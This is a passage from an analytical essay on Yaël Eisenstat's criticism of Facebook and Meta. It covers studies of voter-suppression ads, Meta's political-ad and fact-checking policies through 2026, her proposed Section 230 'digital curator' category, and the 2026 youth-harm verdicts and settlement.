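Kim and colleagues defined suppression broadly. They counted calls to boycott the election and deceptive messages, but also ads promoting third-party candidates and ads attacking a candidate from the viewer's own side. When they compared people who saw suppression ads with people who saw only other political ads, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant difference from people who saw no political ads. They equate the average drop with 4.7 million lost votes, about 1.9 per cent of the entire voting-age population, which assumes that every adult saw one of the ads.

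It is also uncertain whether the ads caused the result. Kim and colleagues argue that people do not choose which ads they see, so self-selection cannot explain it. But Ali and colleagues showed that Facebook's software chooses viewers partly by their predicted response. The people it picked may already have been less likely to vote, in ways the 35 characteristics don't capture. A check against turnout in 2012, before anyone had seen these ads, found little sign of this.

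The results for 2016 and 2020 can both be right. Allcott and colleagues measured the combined effect of all political ads, while Kim and colleagues looked only at ads they classed as discouraging people from voting. The effects of ads that mobilise voters and ads that discourage them could cancel out in an average, and Kim's team did find higher turnout among people who saw ordinary political ads. The rules also differed, since ad buyers did not need Facebook's authorisation in 2016. A drop of 1.9 points also fits within Allcott's range for official voting records.

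I would trust the experiment further on cause and effect, because chance decided who lost the ads.

Allcott and colleagues also found no sign that Black and Hispanic participants reacted differently from others. Together, the studies give more support to Eisenstat's narrow concern at Facebook about ads meant to stop people voting than to her broader claim about custom targeting.

### The rules after 2019

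Facebook kept the exemption for politicians through the dispute. In January 2020 The Journal (2020) contrasted its hands-off policy with Google's new restrictions.

Facebook's main change that year was to limit when political ads could run. It blocked new ones in the final week of the campaign but let ads already running continue. After the polls closed, it stopped all US political ads, and it did not fully lift that pause until March 2021. The final-week block also applied to election offices. A Connecticut official told Votebeat that it would stop his office from advertising voting information if the need became clear only after the deadline.

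The company repeated the block in 2022 and also barred changes to the content or targeting of ads already running, according to Axios' *Meta updates political ads policy ahead of midterms* (2022). In 2024 it extended the block until a few days after the election, and told advertisers the day before the vote (Meta, 2024).

In October 2025, Meta stopped accepting ads about politics, elections and social issues in the European Union, as a new regulation took effect. The regulation requires labels on political ads and people's explicit consent before advertisers use their personal data to target them. Meta called the requirements unworkable. Political ads earned so little that it could afford to drop them rather than run them under strict limits on personal data. Small parties could no longer run political ads on Facebook there, an option both Zuckerberg and Eisenstat had wanted to protect.

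For the 2026 US midterms, Meta (2026) kept authorisation, "paid for by" labels and the final-week block. Its reason for the block was that opponents may not have time to contest new claims in the last days of a campaign. Advertisers also had to disclose some uses of AI in political ads, and in June Meta began adding information to ads when it detected the use of outside AI tools.

Meta had by then replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, which users write and rate. A note appears only when contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. Users can propose notes on politicians' posts, which the fact-checkers were not allowed to check.

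## Advocacy and new evidence, 2020 to 2026

After the op-ed, Eisenstat wrote less about Facebook's rules and more about who could force the company to change. In her 2020 TED talk, *Dear Facebook, this is how you're breaking democracy*, she described how social media companies encourage inflammatory content and called on governments to hold them accountable.

On 25 September 2020 she joined the "Real Facebook Oversight Board", a group of 25 outside critics. The name mocked the Oversight Board, which Facebook had created and funded to review its decisions to remove or keep particular posts. Unlike the official board, which could overrule Facebook on those posts, the critics could only put public pressure on the company.

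Eisenstat thought the official Oversight Board addressed the wrong problem. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, she argued in the Daily Beast that the process was about Facebook's power, not Trump's free speech. The board judges one post or account at a time, which leaves the ranking and targeting tools unchanged, but it gave users an outside appeal they had not had before.

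She also wanted former employees of the companies to be free to talk. In the Washington Post, she attacked nondisparagement clauses, in which departing employees promise not to criticise the company. These clauses may be one reason no former colleague has publicly backed her account of 2018. They are a weaker explanation for why none has disputed it, since people who sign them can still defend Facebook.

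### A law for "digital curators"

Eisenstat's main legal proposal concerns Section 230, which stops courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of what its users post. She called it "basically a subsidy" in an October 2019 interview with the Australian trade publication Mi3, but she does not want Congress to repeal it.

Eisenstat told O'Leary that if she put illegal material on a website she had built with Squarespace, which hosts other people's sites, she should be responsible and Squarespace should not. Facebook and YouTube do more than host, because they use software to choose what each person sees. She wanted to keep the immunity for hosting and add a category of "digital curators" with their own obligations, which could include making their recommendation and ad-targeting systems transparent. After the Capitol riot, Eisenstat (2021) wrote that it was "absurd"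 to give companies immunity as "internet intermediaries" when they connect users to hate groups and recommend conspiracy theorists.

A case involving TikTok shows what Eisenstat's proposal would change. An opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts how Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Chester, Pennsylvania, died in December 2021 after TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video on her For You page, the feed the app selects for each user. Section 230 protects TikTok from liability for storing such a video, though it doesn't protect the person who made it. Eisenstat would keep TikTok's protection for storing the video, so the company would still be immune if a friend had sent the girl a link. Her proposal would remove its immunity for recommending the video. The family could then sue over the recommendation, but they would still have to prove that TikTok was at fault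 and that the recommendation led to Nylah's death.

In August 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached nearly the same result without a new law. It treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, and Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for what other people say. This reasoning could also help platforms, because the First Amendment protects a company's own expression and Congress cannot remove that protection, although it can narrow Section 230.

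The proposal would do less for elections, because removing the immunity only matters where another law makes the conduct wrongful, and most false political claims are legal. A post that gives the wrong voting date might break an election law, but nobody can sue Facebook because political debate has become angrier.

Defenders of Section 230 doubt that the law can treat hosting and curating so differently. Tushnet's (2020) notes, *DOJ Section 230 Roundtable, afternoon*, record an argument about this at the US Justice Department without naming the speakers. One speaker wanted a "digital curator" category for companies that use behavioural data to decide what to amplify, and admitted that someone would have to set the thresholds. Another answered that Congress had meant to encourage curation, which includes demoting vitriolic posts to make a community less toxic.

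Eisenstat's idea has a serious problem. Software selects content whether it pushes abuse up or down a feed, so liability for selecting could discourage companies from demoting abuse as well as from promoting it.

The other main objection is legal cost. A defender of the law at the roundtable spoke of "death by 10,000 duck bites", meaning weak lawsuits that a small business could not afford to fight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also stresses the danger to small platforms. McSherry (2019), in testimony for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, pointed out that the law protects libraries that host reader reviews and local newspapers that allow comments. Most of them would stay protected under Eisenstat's proposal. But a library that lists the most popular reviews first is curating too, so the proposal would need an exemption based on size or on the use of personal data.

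### The demand for transparency

Disclosure rules avoid much of this difficulty. Eisenstat thought researchers and journalists would understand a ranking algorithm, though she did not expect ordinary users to. She also thought companies would try harder to clean up their systems if outsiders could inspect them.

In November 2023 she made a similar demand of AI developers, in her *Written Statement* (2023) to a Senate forum on AI and elections. She was then a vice-president of the Anti-Defamation League, a civil rights group that fights antisemitism, and had run its technology centre since October 2022. She asked legislators to make AI developers publish regular transparency reports, and to consider making them assess risks before releasing a product. She also wanted companies to label AI-generated content and legislators to update laws on election interference and online harassment of election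 officials. Her six recommendations did not include changing Section 230.

In the statement, Eisenstat also gave a firmer account of the 2018 plan to scan political ads for false voting information, calling it "an absolutely achievable solution" using AI and leaving out the human reviewers she had mentioned in 2020. Facebook never ran the scan, so nobody knows how many false ads it would have caught or how many accurate ones it would have flagged.

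### Whether ranking divides people

Eisenstat told the senators that several major platforms reward users for spreading misinformation, because incendiary posts get more engagement than truthful ones. In May 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook employees had warned in a 2018 internal presentation that the company's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". According to American Compass, an opinion site, the Journal's report showed that executives scaled back a successful effort to make Facebook less divisive when they saw it was shrinking their audience. Facebook replied that it had changed since 2016, pointing to a 2018 redesign of the News Feed that favoured posts from friends and family over news.

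The presentation is good evidence of what some employees believed and told the company. It is much weaker evidence that ranking changes people's politics, since people may click on divisive posts because they are already divided. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, removing political ads had no detectable effect on polarisation, which is a reason not to assume that ranking has one.

The direct way to test Eisenstat's claim is to change some people's feeds and compare those people with others whose feeds stay the same. Researchers did this during the 2020 election and published the work in 2023. In another experiment, published in 2025, researchers reranked feeds on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. We can learn more about the claim from such experiments than from an internal slide.

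### What Facebook put first

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the Wall Street Journal. Some concerned the 2018 redesign that Facebook had cited in its defence. The new ranking gave extra weight to comments and reshares, and staff warned that this rewarded outrage.

Employees proposed reducing the boost for posts that the software predicted people would reshare widely. Facebook made this change for posts about politics and health. But according to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it if doing so would materially reduce the interactions the redesign was meant to increase.

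Zuckerberg replied in October 2021 that it was "deeply illogical" to accuse Facebook of pushing angry content for profit, because advertisers do not want their ads next to it. This rebuts a claim about intent, but Eisenstat's argument requires only that the company pursued engagement and tolerated the side effects, which is consistent with the memo. Still, interactions are not the same as revenue, and Facebook had applied the fix to political posts, the ones most relevant to elections.

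Outsiders may see fewer documents like these in future. Meta changed how it handled internal research after Haugen's disclosures, and said it wanted to ensure the research was accurate and of high quality. Savage (2025), a former Meta researcher who had gathered evidence of harm to children using its virtual reality headsets, disputed this in written answers to the Senate. She wrote that the company's lawyers had been forbidding research on certain topics, not improving research methods.

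Reuters' November 2025 report on scam advertising is closer to Eisenstat's old job in business integrity.

### The end of US fact-checking

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and presented the decision as a return to free expression. Eisenstat disagreed in an MSNBC interview, listed on her website as *Meta's Fact Checking Move Has Nothing to Do With Free Speech*. She also wrote an article for the Bulwark, an online political magazine, whose subtitle said that Zuckerberg was making changes "to appease Donald Trump".

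The timing, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, makes her explanation plausible. But Zuckerberg had said since at least 2019 that a private company should not judge what politicians say, so he may also have believed his argument. The programme had never covered politicians' ads, so ending it changed little in the dispute that had made Eisenstat known. The Bulwark subtitle added that the changes would not fix Facebook's harms to civic and political life, which is close to her 2019 view that fact-checking distracted from the business model.

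She returned to the business model in May 2026, in her opening keynote at a digital rights forum in Barcelona. According to the organisers, Mobile World Capital, she said that disinformation had always existed but that the internet had changed its scale and the incentives behind it. She warned that the tools companies use to sell people products are also used to target them with political narratives. Meta had stopped accepting political ads in the European Union seven months earlier, so on Facebook her warning applied there mainly to unpaid posts. She also said that the companies now offered people less protection than they had over the past decade.

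### Children and the design cases

In January 2024, Eisenstat joined the Cybersafety Research Center, a research group based at New York University and formerly called Cybersecurity for Democracy. She is its director of policy and impact. Its co-director, Damon McCoy, had studied campaigns' Facebook ads in 2018. Much of Eisenstat's recent work there concerns children rather than elections.

In June 2025 the centre joined the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and others in filing a brief with the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. State attorneys general had sued Meta, alleging that it designed its apps to be addictive for children, and Meta had invoked Section 230. The coalition argued that Section 230 does not block such claims (EPIC, 2025).

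This approach asks judges to read the existing law more narrowly, whereas Eisenstat's 2019 proposal asked Congress for a new category. It also targets features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notification timing, which work the same way whatever the content. Meta replied in January 2026 that the claims went to "the heart of what the statute intends to protect" (quoted in Atkins, 2026, *Section 230 Knocks Down Addiction MDL, Meta Tells 9th Circ*). The court decided it had no jurisdiction to hear the appeal at that stage, so it left the question open.

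In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta liable for harming young users, and the Los Angeles jury also found against YouTube. Women's Agenda's *Why the big tech ruling on harm won't make kids safer online* puts the damages against Meta at just under $380 million. The companies said they would appeal. Before the Los Angeles trial, the judge had ruled that a company could be liable for a feature like infinite scroll even if the feature harmed users by keeping them watching harmful content. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies' accountability*, this focus on design got the cases past the legal barriers that had stopped earlier suits.

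In *For Meta, The Mask Is Off*, published the following week, Eisenstat welcomed the verdicts as a sign that the Section 230 shield was "finally cracking". She wrote that Meta was "guilty" and that the trials had proved "beyond a doubt" that it knew of the harm. These were civil cases, in which juries do not decide guilt and the standard of proof is lower than in criminal trials. Her centre was also involved in the New Mexico case. McCoy and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety engineer who is a fellow at the centre, testified, and the state had modelled its undercover tests on an investigation by the centre and the Wall Street Journal.

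But jurors in these trials could compare former employees' testimony with internal documents, and Meta could contest both, which was not the case with Eisenstat's account of 2018. According to Eisenstat, the documents included staff warnings to senior leaders about the harm to young users.

Geist (2026) doubted the legal theory, which he called a "doctrinal workaround". He thought a statutory duty to act responsibly would be a more durable basis for accountability. His view is closer to Eisenstat's original proposal than to the cases she was celebrating.

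On 26 August 2026, eight days into the trial in the attorneys general's case, the states announced a settlement in which Meta agreed to pay $12 billion over ten years without admitting wrongdoing. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point' for reining in Big Tech* (2026) reported that Meta would pay another $5 billion if YouTube, TikTok and Snap reached similar deals. The full $17 billion would average $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

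Some of the terms resemble what Eisenstat had been asking for since 2019. The proposed settlement, which needed a court's approval, would give an independent auditor broad access to Meta's information and let the auditor take concerns to the attorneys general. Users under 18 could choose a feed that does not use an algorithm to target them, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta also accepted a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s and a block between midnight and 6am, which only a parent could lift.

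Adults would keep the feed they had. EPIC, in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), objected that even teenagers would have to switch to the other feed themselves unless a parent required it, and that Meta could continue using behavioural data to keep people on its apps. EPIC proposed that every user's feed draw by default only on preferences the user has expressed, and that adults could opt in to anything more. That would come much closer to changing the business model Eisenstat objects to, while still allowing a platform to rank posts.
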